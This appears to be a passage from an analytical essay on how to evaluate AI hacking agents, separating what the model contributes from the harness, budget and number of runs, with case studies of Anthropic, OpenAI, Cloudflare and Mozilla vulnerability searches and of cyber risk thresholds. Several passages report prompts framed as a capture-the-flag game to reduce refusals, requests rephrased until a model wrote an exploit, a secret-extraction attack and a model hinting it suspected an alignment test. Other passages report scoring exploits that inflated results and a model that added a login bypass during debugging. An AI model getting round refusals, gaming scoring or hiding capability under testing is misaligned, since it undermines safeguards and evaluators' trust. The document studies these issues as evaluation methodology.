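| Targets: a representative set of real programs | Programs, networks or devices whose solutions the model has not seen | In part, because training can spoil a public set |
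| Seeds: describe them and give every fuzzer the same ones | Hints, starting files, passwords and starting access | Whole |
| Run time: at least 24 hours, with a plot of progress | Tokens, time or money per run, with a curve of success against budget | In part: the plot carries over, the 24 hours do not |
| Trials: at least ten, with a measure of uncertainty | Repeated runs on each of many tasks | Whole, though long runs are expensive |
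| Ground truth: count known bugs instead of crashes | Known vulnerabilities or hidden flags, and a check on how the agent succeeded | In part, because an open search has no complete list of bugs |
| Equal resources: the same processors and time | The same money or tokens, tools and tuning effort | In part, because no single unit is fair to every system |
| Published artefacts: code, versions and data | Harness code, logs, task files and the exact model version | In part, and not at all for the weights of a closed model |

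An agent needs two baselines because the model and the harness may both be new. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compared penetration-testing agents but ran an open-weight model only in the weaker harness and a frontier model only in the stronger one. The researchers acknowledge that they can't attribute the difference in results to a single cause. Running the frontier model in the weaker harness as well would have helped identify one.

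The rule about seeds needs the least adjustment. A hint, such as a password or the name of a faulty file, gives an agent a head start, much as a good seed does for a fuzzer. Evaluators can measure the head start by doing a second set of runs without the hint.

For run time, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) gets a budget curve from one set of runs, much as McFadyen and colleagues did, but in dollars as well as tokens. The researchers don't tell the agent its budget. If it knew it had $20, it might plan a long search, and its progress after the first $2 would then be a poor guide to what it could do with only $2.

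*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) recommends setting the same budget for every system before the experiment, along with rules for how each system may divide it. Otherwise, an evaluator could use one system's budget for a single long run and another's for ten short ones, then choose the division that gives the better result. The hours that people spend improving each harness are harder to equalise, so evaluators should at least report them.

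In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), government institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two open-source models on hacking tasks. They started from a shared baseline of ten runs per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and the same basic tools. Each institute then varied particular settings, such as the token limit. The shared baseline made it easier to trace a changed result to a changed setting.

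### Where the analogy breaks down

Unlike a fuzzer, a model may have seen a challenge's solution during training. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites the CTFusion study, in which agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in a reused collection and 6.3% in live competitions. The live challenges may have been harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap. Looking up answers online is easier to detect than memorisation. Web search raised one agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the flags it submitted came from public solutions.

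In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2026) tested directly for memorised code by giving seven models the first half of 100 functions from a well-known collection of vulnerabilities and asking them to complete each one. No model reproduced any of the functions, even approximately. This is reassuring about that collection and those models, which are now old. But a model can learn how a famous bug works without being able to reproduce the code. Bugs that became public after a model's training data ends are safer test targets, although every new model makes some of them unusable.

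A company can also withdraw a hosted model at any time, or update it and keep the name, whereas researchers can still download an old fuzzer years later. Evertz and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by placing a secret in the prompt and trying to extract it. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on one version and 16.11% on the other. A paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could therefore have reported either figure.

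Downloadable models are easier to preserve, but their names can be ambiguous too. People often compress them by storing each weight with fewer bits. In the same test, attacks on an 8-bit version of CodeLlama from one source succeeded 14% of the time, while attacks on an 8-bit version from another source succeeded 63% of the time. An evaluator should publish a fingerprint of the model file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if the file does.

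Unlike a fuzzer, a model can refuse a task or recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI describes a test by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which GPT-5.5 had reason to believe that high scores might lead its developers to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but Apollo found signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with 0% in a version without the threat. Although the scores give little sign of deliberate underperformance, a model that recognises the test may behave differently elsewhere. Evaluators should report refusals separately from failed attempts and check both for signs of test awareness.

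Engineers can tune a harness to the test set. This is a known problem in fuzzing, but it is worse with a harness because its prompts are ordinary text. An engineer who has watched an agent fail can add a sentence of advice that almost gives away the answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide by government institutes from nine countries and the EU, recommends recording every change to the test procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers could then see whether a high score came from one sensible design or from the best of 50 attempts. Keeping a separate set of tasks for the final test is better protection than keeping this record.

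Publishing everything can do harm. A fuzzing paper can usually release its crashing inputs once the maintainers have fixed the bugs, but an agent's log may contain a complete working attack and the reasoning that produced it. Happe and Cito defend releasing their harness on the grounds that the danger comes mainly from the model, but this argument is weaker for a harness that makes a much larger difference. Later models may also train on published solutions, which would spoil the test. Evaluators can give independent reviewers the full logs and publish the counts, the harness description and a cryptographic hash of each withheld exploit. When they later release an exploit, readers can use the hash to check that it is the one originally withheld.

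### What existing proposals require

OpenAI's playbook bases its recommendations on the claim an evaluation is meant to support. It recommends a shared harness for comparing models, the strongest realistic harness for claims about capability, and the strongest credible attack for the relevant kind of attacker when testing safeguards. A score from a basic harness can be good evidence for a comparison but poor evidence that a model lacks a capability.

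OpenAI wants reports to describe the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the methods used to get the best performance, and the checks for cheating, refusals and similar problems. If performance is still rising at the largest budget, evaluators should call the score a lower bound. These checks can change a result considerably. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, but this fell to about six hours once METR stopped counting successes that exploited flaws in the scoring.

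The playbook's reporting list does not include a minimum number of runs, a margin of error or the hours people spent on the harness, and it does not require the same test on an earlier model. Evaluators may leave out details for security or confidentiality reasons, which is reasonable for exploits but could also let them describe a harness vaguely. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because outsiders will test its models, among others, under these rules. Still, the requirement to match the harness to the claim is a good one and would prevent many of the misunderstandings that arise when a score is reported alone.

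Evertz and colleagues focus on the model and its data. They examined 72 papers on language models and security from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, looking for nine common problems. Two reviewers read each paper independently and discussed their disagreements. Every paper had at least one of the nine problems.

| Problem | Papers affected, of 72 | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|
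| Not enough detail to identify the exact model | 62 | 0 |
| Test data may have been in the training data | 47 | 10 |
| Findings about one model extended to others without testing | 34 | 5 |
| Input cut off because it was too long for the model | 24 | 10 |
| One fixed prompt for every model, or a prompt too vague for the task | 23 | 5 |
| Model may have relied on irrelevant features | 22 | 2 |
| Internet training data not checked for tampering | 20 | 0 |
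| Labels written by a model and not checked | 15 | 9 |
| Model trained on text from other models | 10 | 0 |

These counts include papers where the problem affected only part of the work, or was likely but not certain. Missing model details are the easiest problem to fix, yet none of the 62 papers acknowledged it.

The researchers used case studies to measure how much such problems can matter. In one, they trained a small model to detect vulnerable code and deliberately added 20% of the test examples to its training data. Its F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1, rose by 0.08 to 0.11, and it kept rising almost in proportion as they added more. In another, they found that about half of the vulnerable functions in three popular collections were longer than 512 tokens. Eight of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection had used at least one model with a 512-token limit. If the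 faulty line comes after the limit, the model can't find it, and the evaluator will wrongly conclude that the model lacks skill. Current models can read far more, but a harness that summarises a long run can also lose the important line.

A third case study covered differences between model versions. In the last case study, a small model was repeatedly trained on code written by its predecessor, and its output became less stable over ten generations.

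Evertz and colleagues recommend naming the exact model and access date, describing the prompts and settings, checking a sample of any model-written labels, and testing for leaked data. The nine problems they list do not include unequal budgets, missing tools or too few runs, probably because most models in the period they studied answered questions rather than working for hours as agents. Over half of the papers concerned the security of language models themselves, so the percentages are not a direct estimate for hacking agents.

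### A reference harness and a benchmark of real systems

Cochise supplies one of the two baselines that an agent needs. Happe and Cito published its code, the logs of their test runs, and programs that replay a run or calculate its cost. The harness labels every call to the model with its purpose, so a researcher can see, for example, how much of the budget went on recovering from failed commands. It stores the logs on a separate machine from the one the agent controls, so the agent can't alter them. Others can study the logs without setting up the test network, which needs about 190 gigabytes of storage.

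Happe and Cito ran two models five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 compromised an average of 38 accounts per hour and Gemini 3 Flash compromised 16, but Gemini cost $0.11 per account, compared with $0.74 for Opus. Each model took control of the whole network in three of its five runs. Five runs are too few to show which model is more likely to do so, because three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%.

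A low score in Cochise doesn't show that a model is incapable, because the harness is deliberately simple. Cochise's tests begin with access to a machine inside the network, so they leave out the initial break-in, as well as attackers who guide the agent by hand. Happe and Cito think their test network is already too easy to measure much further progress.

To test agents on harder targets, Irregular released *FrontierCyber* in late June 2026, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). The benchmark uses real phones, databases and other systems, with their normal defences on where possible. Each challenge fixes the system, the goal, and the agent's starting access, tools and budget, but not the route. A hidden flag confirms success. Irregular also places markers that reveal partial progress. For example, it might install an app with a unique name on a phone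 and check whether that name appears in the reasoning of an agent that should have access only to the browser.

Because nobody knows the solution beforehand, Irregular has to predict each challenge's difficulty from features such as the programming language, how thoroughly others have already examined the code, and how many steps an attack will probably need. After the runs, Irregular compares these predictions with what the models achieved. The resulting scale is more useful than a count of solved challenges, but it is partly circular. If Irregular lowered a challenge's difficulty because several models solved it, each model's rating would depend on which others took part. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a well-defended system may have no weakness that any attacker could exploit from the given starting point.

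Real systems change, so Irregular records the exact version of every challenge and advises comparing models only on the same version and at the same time. A challenge becomes easier once someone publishes the vulnerability, even if the test machine stays the same. An evaluator comparing a new model with an old one must therefore rerun the old model rather than reuse its score from three months earlier. Irregular's design is promising, but outsiders can't check a result from the announcement alone. It gives no success rates, numbers of runs or description of the harness, and leaves the full scoring method for a later report.

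Government guidance covers agents less well. The International Network excludes them from its guide, partly because their harnesses raise additional problems, and refers readers to other documents. One of these, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from NIST (the US standards institute that includes CAISI), does cover agents, but its recommendations are voluntary. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finalised a separate voluntary testing framework in August 2026 without publishing the document or its metrics. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether it called for any of the information in the table of fuzzing rules.

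### A short reporting form

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a minimum report that comes closer to what is needed for attribution. It includes the exact model, the harness, repeated trials, costs and how often people intervened. It also separates outcomes the agent completed from those someone else verified. The main item to add for attribution is a run of the same setup with an earlier model.

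The form below describes an invented evaluation of two models on 40 memory bugs in open-source programs. All the bugs became public after both models' training cutoffs.

| Item | What to report | Invented evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the test is meant to show | The new model can reproduce more of these bugs than the earlier one in the same harness |
| Versions | Models, settings, harness, targets and dates | Dated versions of both models, same reasoning setting; harness 2.1; fingerprints of all target files; all runs on 3–9 November |
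| Harness | Code, or a description detailed enough to rebuild it | Published code; one agent, with automatic summaries of long runs |
| Tools | Every program the agent can use, and its internet access | Shell, compiler, debugger and memory-error detector; no internet |
| Hints | Information and access at the start | Source code and the name of the folder containing the bug |
| Budget curve | Success rate at several budgets | New model: 22% at $2, 35% at $5, 48% at $20. Earlier model: 12%, 17%, 19% |
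| Human work | Hours before, during and after the runs | 60 hours tuning the harness with the new model on 15 other bugs; none during runs; 30 hours checking results |
| Oracle | What counts as success, and who checks it | The input crashes a clean copy of the faulty program and not the repaired one; a person reads each successful run |
| All attempts | Every run, including failures and refusals | 200 runs: 96 successes, 58 out of money, 31 stopped early, 8 refusals, 4 technical faults, 3 false successes |
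| Earlier model | The same setup and the same list of outcomes | 200 runs: 38 successes, 48 out of money, 101 stopped early, 10 refusals, 2 technical faults, 1 false success |

The evaluator ran each model five times on each bug. At the $20 limit, the new model leads by 29 percentage points, and resampling the 40 bugs gives a 95% interval of 17 to 41 points. The evaluator spent $1,800 on the new model's runs, or about $19 per success, and $1,200 on the earlier model's, or about $32 per success. These figures support the claim in the first row well.

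The 29-point gap may not all reflect a difference in skill, because the other rows show that the earlier model stopped early in half of its runs and that the evaluator spent all 60 hours of tuning on the new one. A prompt that tells the agent to keep trying might narrow the gap with little effort, so the evaluator should give the earlier model a similar amount of tuning and run the test again. The new model's score was still rising at $20, so 48% is a lower bound for this harness. Both models were also told which folder to search, so neither score is a good estimate of how often they would find these bugs when searching the whole program.

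## What "no custom harness" claims establish

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and announced that the model had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software without a custom harness. That statement fills in one row of the reporting form above and leaves most of the others blank, but it still encourages readers to credit the model with the discoveries. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), for example, said the model found the vulnerabilities "with little to no prompting".

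### Two kinds of harness in the February search

In the technical post behind the announcement, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues say they put the model in a simulated computer with the latest versions of the projects. They gave it ordinary utilities, debuggers and fuzzers, but no instructions for using them and no "custom harness that would have given it specialized knowledge" of how to find vulnerabilities. This claim is only about specialized knowledge; the model still had a harness and good tools.

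The same post mentions security teams that invest in "fuzzing infrastructure and custom harnesses". "Harnesses" there probably means fuzz drivers, which the February search did use. Nicholas Carlini explained in March on the podcast episode *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2026) that most of the 500 bugs came from projects in OSS-Fuzz, where people had already written the drivers. The researchers asked the model to do the fuzzer's job by finding an input that would trigger the memory-error detector.

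A fuzz driver contains human knowledge about its target, because somebody chose a function that handles outside data and wrote the code that prepares it for testing. The model began with a way into each program and a reliable oracle. But fuzzers had used the same drivers for years without finding these bugs, so the drivers alone can't explain the result. Carlini chose OSS-Fuzz partly for this reason. The search is good evidence that an agent running Opus 4.6 finds bugs that fuzzers miss, but weaker evidence of what it could do where nobody had written a driver.

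Carlini added two details that the post leaves out. The researchers ran the model about 20 times on each entry point, and on some it found a bug in only two runs. At that rate, 20 runs have an 88% chance of finding the bug at least once, so the count of 500 depends partly on the number of runs. The prompt also told the model that it was playing a capture-the-flag game, partly to keep it from refusing. Repeated runs and the game prompt are both forms of elicitation, though neither contradicts the claim about the harness.

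### What the April set-up contains

Carlini and colleagues describe the set-up for Claude Mythos Preview in more detail and call it simple. The table divides it into parts.

| Part | Where the security knowledge comes from | How it could affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Container with the program and its source code | None needed, beyond building the program | The agent can test its guesses |
| Memory-error detector | The detector's designers | Confirms crashes and exposes hidden errors |
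| Claude Code, a general coding agent | Mainly the model | Controls memory, commands and long runs |
| One-paragraph prompt asking for a vulnerability | Almost none | Sets the goal |
| Ranking of files from 1 to 5 | The researchers' criteria, applied by the model | Saves money |
| A different file for each agent | None | Spreads the search over the project |
| Many parallel runs | None | Gives rare successes more chances |
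| Final agent that filters reports | A short question, answered by the model | Removes false and trivial findings |
| Human triage | Professional security reviewers | Decides which findings reach maintainers |

The ranking is the clearest case of security knowledge in the harness. It gives the highest score to files that read data from the internet or check passwords, a rule most programmers could have written. A user with enough money could also skip the ranking and search every file, so the ranking probably affects the cost of finding a bug more than the ability to find one.

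Giving each agent a different file requires no security knowledge, but it may matter more. Carlini told the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast that the model does roughly the same thing each time it starts from the same prompt. A different file name gives the model a new starting point, from which it can follow the code into other files.

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes what happened without such a division. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had early access to Mythos Preview and tested it on more than 50 of its own code repositories. It had learned from earlier work with AI models that a generic coding agent working on a whole repository produced findings but covered the code poorly. Cloudflare roughly estimates that one session on 100,000 lines of code usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of the places an attacker might target before the model's context fills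 up. This suggests that a few lines of code for handing out files can change the result considerably.

The final agent also tests the reports as well as tidying them. Carlini's most common false finding in web applications began when the model added code that let it log in without permission, to help with debugging. After the harness had summarised the run several times, the model discovered this bypass and reported it as a vulnerability. A separate agent then tested the report on a clean copy of the application and rejected it. The model supplied the knowledge needed to reject the report, but the harness supplied the fresh context and the clean copy.

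"No custom harness" could support at least five conclusions, and each needs different evidence.

| Possible conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model can do this at least once | A confirmed new bug, found without a person pointing to it |
| Someone without security skills could do it | Trials with such people, including the failures |
| The new model caused the gain over earlier models | An earlier model with the same harness, budget and targets |
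| A better harness would add little | The same model in a harness that engineers had worked hard to improve |
| This is the model's limit | Several strong harnesses, with scores that stop rising as the budget grows |

### Finding a bug at least once

The February post easily supports the first conclusion, which requires only one success, however many other runs failed. Opus 4.6 first tried fuzzing GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, and then reading its code, but neither worked. It then found an earlier security fix in the project's change history and looked for other calls to the same function that might lack it. It found one and built a file that crashed the program. The bug was unknown, so the model could not have remembered it from training, and the maintainers have since patched it.

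Airbus Protect (2026), a security consultancy, discusses a 16-year-old bug that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg and objects that outsiders can't separate the model's reasoning from expert guidance unless they can audit the prompts and the harness. Carlini and colleagues summarise their prompt, and nothing in the summary would guide a model to that bug. But the full prompt may contain guidance that the summary omits. Carlini said in the podcast that the prompt for an earlier search was perhaps 30 lines long and that Claude had written it. Anthropic could answer most of the objection by publishing the exact prompts and full logs for bugs that maintainers have already fixed.

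Many of the other findings are harder to check. As of 22 May 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects, and to its knowledge maintainers had patched 97, according to company figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) finds the small number of patches odd and calls Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem". That objection is a good reason to be cautious about the totals, but the 97 patches are still ample evidence that the model can find real bugs.

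### Doing it without security skills

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is direct evidence that getting an exploit from the model does not always require security training. However, the paper doesn't report how many engineers tried, how many failed, which programs they chose or whether they used a security researcher's harness. Engineers at AI companies also tend to be good programmers and to have experts nearby.

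Opus 4.6 needed little guidance from the prompt to find a critical vulnerability in Ghost, a widely used publishing system for websites. Carlini used the same prompt for every system of this kind, and it didn't explain what types of flaw to look for. The vulnerability let an outsider take over the administrator's account, and Opus 4.6 also wrote the exploit. Carlini checked the result by hand before reporting it, which a beginner might not have known how to do, although a working exploit is fairly convincing evidence by itself.

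Other searches relied on expertise that is harder to see. Carlini mentions asking the model to ignore null-pointer crashes, which are often harmless. The instruction is one sentence, but only someone who has read many crash reports would think to write it. A beginner can now copy it and the rest of the set-up from public descriptions, so publishing the method has lowered the skill required.

To judge what beginners can expect, readers would also need to know how often a search finds nothing, but the February post doesn't say how many projects the researchers searched. Help Net Security's news report *Anthropic* gives later, more informative figures. The company had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview and found 23,019 possible issues, and the model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Anthropic and six security firms assessed 1,752 of these and judged more than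 90% to be real. *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code* (Yan, 2026) adds that 1,094 of the 1,752, or 62%, kept their high or critical rating.

These numbers suggest that a beginner who trusted the model's reports would usually be right that a problem existed, but would often overestimate its severity. They don't show how many projects produced no findings, or how well beginners would do. A better test would give people without security experience the same targets, time and money, randomly assign half of them an older model, and publish every result.

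### Crediting the new model with the gain

Carlini, Lucas and colleagues write that Opus 4.6 is "notably better" at finding serious vulnerabilities than previous models, but their post doesn't report running any of them, so readers can't tell how many of the 500 bugs required the new model. If Opus 4.5 would have found 400 of them with the same drivers and 20 runs each, the upgrade added 100. Carlini told Security Cryptography Whatever that Opus 4.5 had been the bigger step and that 4.6 improved on it further. This is one researcher's impression, but it makes it more likely that Opus 4.5 would have found many of the same bugs.

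The April post gives better evidence. Carlini and colleagues ran earlier models on two internal tests, and Mythos Preview's large lead in writing exploits is hard to explain by anything but the model. They also say they used the same simple harness as in their earlier searches. That removes one possible cause of the increase in new bugs, but the budget, targets and number of runs may still have differed. It is also unclear how much of the setup stayed the same. The February bugs came mostly from existing fuzz drivers, while the April method starts from source files, as did some of the team's later searches with Opus 4.6.

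Spending is the main alternative explanation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined 21 organisations that had access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. The number of high and critical vulnerabilities recorded in their software was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Organisations might have reached the May figure, 3.6 times the 2025 level, with an older model by searching much more. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding bugs on a fixed budget is uncertain.

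Epoch AI also points out that people had tested two versions of Mythos Preview, an early checkpoint and the stronger model that Glasswing members received in April. The early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. Some of the public disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was a large advance came from comparing different models with the same name.

Two outside companies came closer to a controlled comparison. One of them, Cloudflare, ran other frontier models in the harness it used for Mythos Preview. Those models found "a fair number" of the same bugs but usually stopped before combining them into a working attack, which Mythos Preview could do. This fits Epoch AI's conclusion. However, Cloudflare gives no counts, and it had adapted the harness to Mythos Preview's strengths, so the other models may have been at a disadvantage.

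Mozilla could also swap models within one system for finding Firefox bugs, and it reports that each model upgrade improved every stage. Of the 423 security bugs Mozilla fixed in April, about 37 came from other models in this system and about 308 from Mythos Preview. Mozilla doesn't say how many runs each model had, so the ratio can't measure the difference between them. The order of the searches matters too, because Opus 4.6 had worked on Firefox first and probably found some of the easier bugs.

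### Whether a better harness would help

Good results from a plain set-up don't show that a more elaborate one is unnecessary, and none of Anthropic's posts reports a test of this. Asked about the February search, Carlini said that a better harness would almost certainly have found more bugs, but that a new model would probably arrive before the work was finished.

Anthropic's other searches also suggest that harness work helps. A colleague of Carlini's probably spent a couple of weeks building infrastructure, most of it reusable, for the search of Firefox with Opus 4.6. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report scanning nearly 6,000 files. They found that Claude works best when it can check its own work with a trusted tool, which they call a task verifier, and say such tools helped it discover the Firefox bugs. The April post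 also mentions researchers who built harnesses so that Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities into exploits without human help.

In June 2026, Anthropic published its *Defending Code Reference Harness* for other people to adapt. It includes instructions for modelling threats, scanning code, sorting reports and writing patches, based on work with Glasswing members. This doesn't contradict the February claim, because a model can find some bugs in a plain set-up and still find more, or find them more cheaply, in a better one.

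Cloudflare's final design is an example of a more elaborate harness. One agent first maps the repository and describes its parts. About 50 others then search in parallel, each looking for one type of attack in one area. A separate agent tries to disprove every finding, and another checks whether an attacker could reach the bug from outside. Areas with poor coverage go back into the queue. Cloudflare found that adding a second agent with a different prompt removed much more noise than telling the first agent to be careful. It did not publish the number of bugs found with and without each stage, so its account is good evidence that the harness was useful in practice but gives little evidence of how much each part contributed.

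Carlini's best argument for plain harnesses is that elaborate ones go out of date. In late 2024, Carlini wrote one that let a model edit only six files and run three commands, because earlier models tended to break the machine when given more freedom. That harness later prevented newer models from reading code while other jobs ran in the background. Carlini also recalled a science benchmark on which Opus 4.5 scored about 40% in the benchmark's original harness and about 92% in Claude Code.

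These examples show that removing restrictions can help a strong model, but not that the choice of harness has stopped mattering. If Carlini's figures are right, changing the harness more than doubled the same model's score. Claude Code is also far from a minimal program, even though its users don't have to build it.

### Why the result is not the model's limit

The better the argument that Anthropic put little work into the harness, the weaker the argument that its results show the most the model can do. Carlini said that Claude Code made it hard for the model to use a debugger interactively. Instead of adding one command to a running session, the model restarted the program and repeated all the earlier commands. If an investigation needs 20 commands, this method runs

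$$1 + 2 + \dots + 20 = \frac{20 \times 21}{2} = 210$$

commands. A harness that kept the session open would need only 20. The model might also use debuggers more often with a better prompt, since Carlini found that it usually preferred just to read the code.

The failures in the April post have the same limitation. Mythos Preview found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps different cloud customers' programs apart, but could not turn it into a working exploit. It also failed to exploit Linux kernel bugs remotely. Reporting these failures is useful because developers often publish only successes. But the model was tested in only one harness, and nobody reports how the chance of success changed with more attempts. Carlini expected another pass over Firefox with Opus 4.6 to find more bugs, but had no measurements showing where the gains would end.

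A model may also refuse a task it could complete. Cloudflare reports that Mythos Preview declined to study one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another case, it confirmed several serious bugs but would not write a demonstration exploit until someone rephrased the request. An evaluator who stopped at the first refusal in each case would have recorded two failures that had little to do with skill.

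### The case for a plain set-up, and its limits

A plain set-up does rule out some explanations. In the experiment by Riegler and colleagues, a tiny model appeared to find nine bugs because the harness contained handwritten patterns and test inputs. Anthropic's description of the April searches excludes anything similar. Nobody had written a rule for recognising the OpenBSD bug, for example, so the model must have done most of the reasoning that led to it.

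The method is also fairly easy to repeat. Carlini used the public version of Opus 4.6, so anyone who could pay for the runs could try the same method on other software. Reproducing a large system built around one company's code would take much longer. This advantage was much smaller for Mythos Preview in April, because only selected organisations had access to the model.

But every harness affects a model's performance. Claude Code determines how the model issues commands, what happens when its context fills up and how easily it can use a debugger. Anthropic develops both Claude Code and the model, and may have trained the model to work well in Claude Code, though the April post doesn't say whether it did. Researchers have measured large drops in performance when they moved other models out of the harnesses they were trained in, although a developer's own harness is not always the best one.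 Running Mythos Preview in another company's harness would show how much of its performance depended on Claude Code.

The word "custom" also has no agreed meaning. A custom harness could be one built for a particular target program, for security work in general, for one model or for one evaluation. Anthropic used the April harness on many projects, so it was not custom in the first sense. The ranking and filtering steps were custom in the second sense, although they were small. Claude Code might be custom in the third. Two developers could therefore use identical software and disagree in good faith about whether it was custom. Reports would be clearer if they named the agent program and its version, published the prompts and listed everything the researchers added.

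### How other developers describe their searches

In its June 2026 announcements, OpenAI credits a larger system. In one search for variants of known vulnerabilities, OpenAI gives each past case to Codex, its coding agent, and then passes the result through an initial check, two checks for false positives, a check for duplicates and a final reporting stage. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*, OpenAI also attributes the usefulness of Daybreak, its wider security programme, to its models, its partners and Codex "as an agentic harness".

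OpenAI uses the phrase "out-of-the-box" for a Codex plugin with ready-made security workflows. The user doesn't have to build a harness because OpenAI has already built one. In its February post, Anthropic uses the same phrase for a model that received no specialised harness. A customer may find both equally easy to use, but only Anthropic's use of the phrase is a claim about what the model can do with general-purpose software. OpenAI also reports scanning 30,000 repositories and more than 30 million commits (recorded changes to code). These figures show the scale of the work, but not how much an earlier model would have found in the same system.

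AISLE drew nearly the opposite conclusion, taking its cheap scan of the FreeBSD kernel as evidence that the system matters more than the model. Each conclusion suits what the company sells. The two results can't show which company is right, because AISLE's scan used only GPT-5.4-nano, while Anthropic's search of the same kernel used only Mythos Preview in a different harness.

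## Comparing results with risk thresholds

Developers use risk thresholds to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. These are levels of capability at which they have said they will add safeguards or restrict a model. Most thresholds refer only to a model, but the evidence is always a score for a whole system, so it matters for this decision whether the model or the rest of the system contributes more to the score.

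### What the thresholds describe

The Frontier Model Forum is a group of leading AI developers. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) quotes its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. The table gives the key wording from three members.

| Developer and level | Key wording | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | A model's effect on what attackers can do |
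| OpenAI, Critical, first route | A "tool-augmented model" that develops zero-day exploits "without human intervention" | A model with tools |
| OpenAI, Critical, second route | New attacks on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal" | A model acting alone |
| Anthropic, Cyber Operations | "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | Help for an attacker, or a model acting alone |
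| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add severe expected harm | The help an attacker gains |

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can either produce working exploits for zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish. OpenAI left out "tool-augmented" when it restated the threshold before releasing GPT-6 Astra, but this makes little practical difference because a model can't attack anything without tools. Neither version covers the harness, the compute budget or the number of attempts, so evaluators have to choose them.

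Google DeepMind's threshold is about expected harm, which depends on how many attackers would use the model and what they could already do without it. A hacking score can't measure that. The closest test is an uplift study, in which researchers give one group the model and another only existing tools, then compare how far each group gets. Anthropic's wording covers both this kind of help and full automation, but it doesn't specify the attacker or the tools to compare against. Amazon's threshold specifies both, describing a moderately skilled attacker, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, who gets help beyond what public research and tools provide.

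The Frontier Model Forum finds that most of its members' thresholds describe some version of either significant help for non-experts or attacks that need no human. It also concedes that its members have not agreed what "significant" means or which security practices make a target well protected. It recommends basing each decision on several kinds of evidence and checking whether a model does much better than the other resources available to attackers.

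### Why success and failure count differently

Suppose a model completes the attack that a threshold describes, running in a plain harness. The conclusion that it has met the threshold depends on three premises:

1. The threshold is about what the model can do in at least one set-up that a real user could assemble, and not in every set-up.
2. The plain harness is a set-up of that kind.
3. The test conditions match the threshold's wording, for example on how well protected the target is and whether people helped.

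If all three are true, one genuine success is enough, and later failures in other harnesses don't change that. A "no custom harness" claim matters for risk mainly because it makes the second premise easy to accept.

Failure needs a much stronger premise, which is that nobody could build a better harness or spend more. In symbols, a model *m* meets the threshold if

$$f(m, h, b) \ge s \quad \text{for at least one available harness } h \text{ and budget } b$$

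where *f* is the score with the other terms fixed and *s* is the success rate that the threshold requires. One pair of *h* and *b* can prove this true, but proving it false means ruling out every pair. Most thresholds don't state *s* either, so it is often unclear whether a model has to succeed once or reliably.

The first premise is false for thresholds based on how much a model helps attackers. If attackers could already complete an attack with older tools, a model's success at it shows no uplift. The third premise can also be false. For example, OpenAI's first route requires that a model can exploit "many" systems, which one break-in does not show.

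AISI was careful about the third premise in April, when Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes its conclusion that the model could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. AISI was equally careful when Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial equipment. It pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the model, which completed both ranges, so the failure was not a lasting limit on Mythos Preview. Because the weights had changed, the newer result doesn't show what the first checkpoint could have done with more help.

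Even within one harness, failures can be weak evidence. The earlier figure of 26%, the highest success rate compatible with ten failures in a row at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* at which ten failures have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

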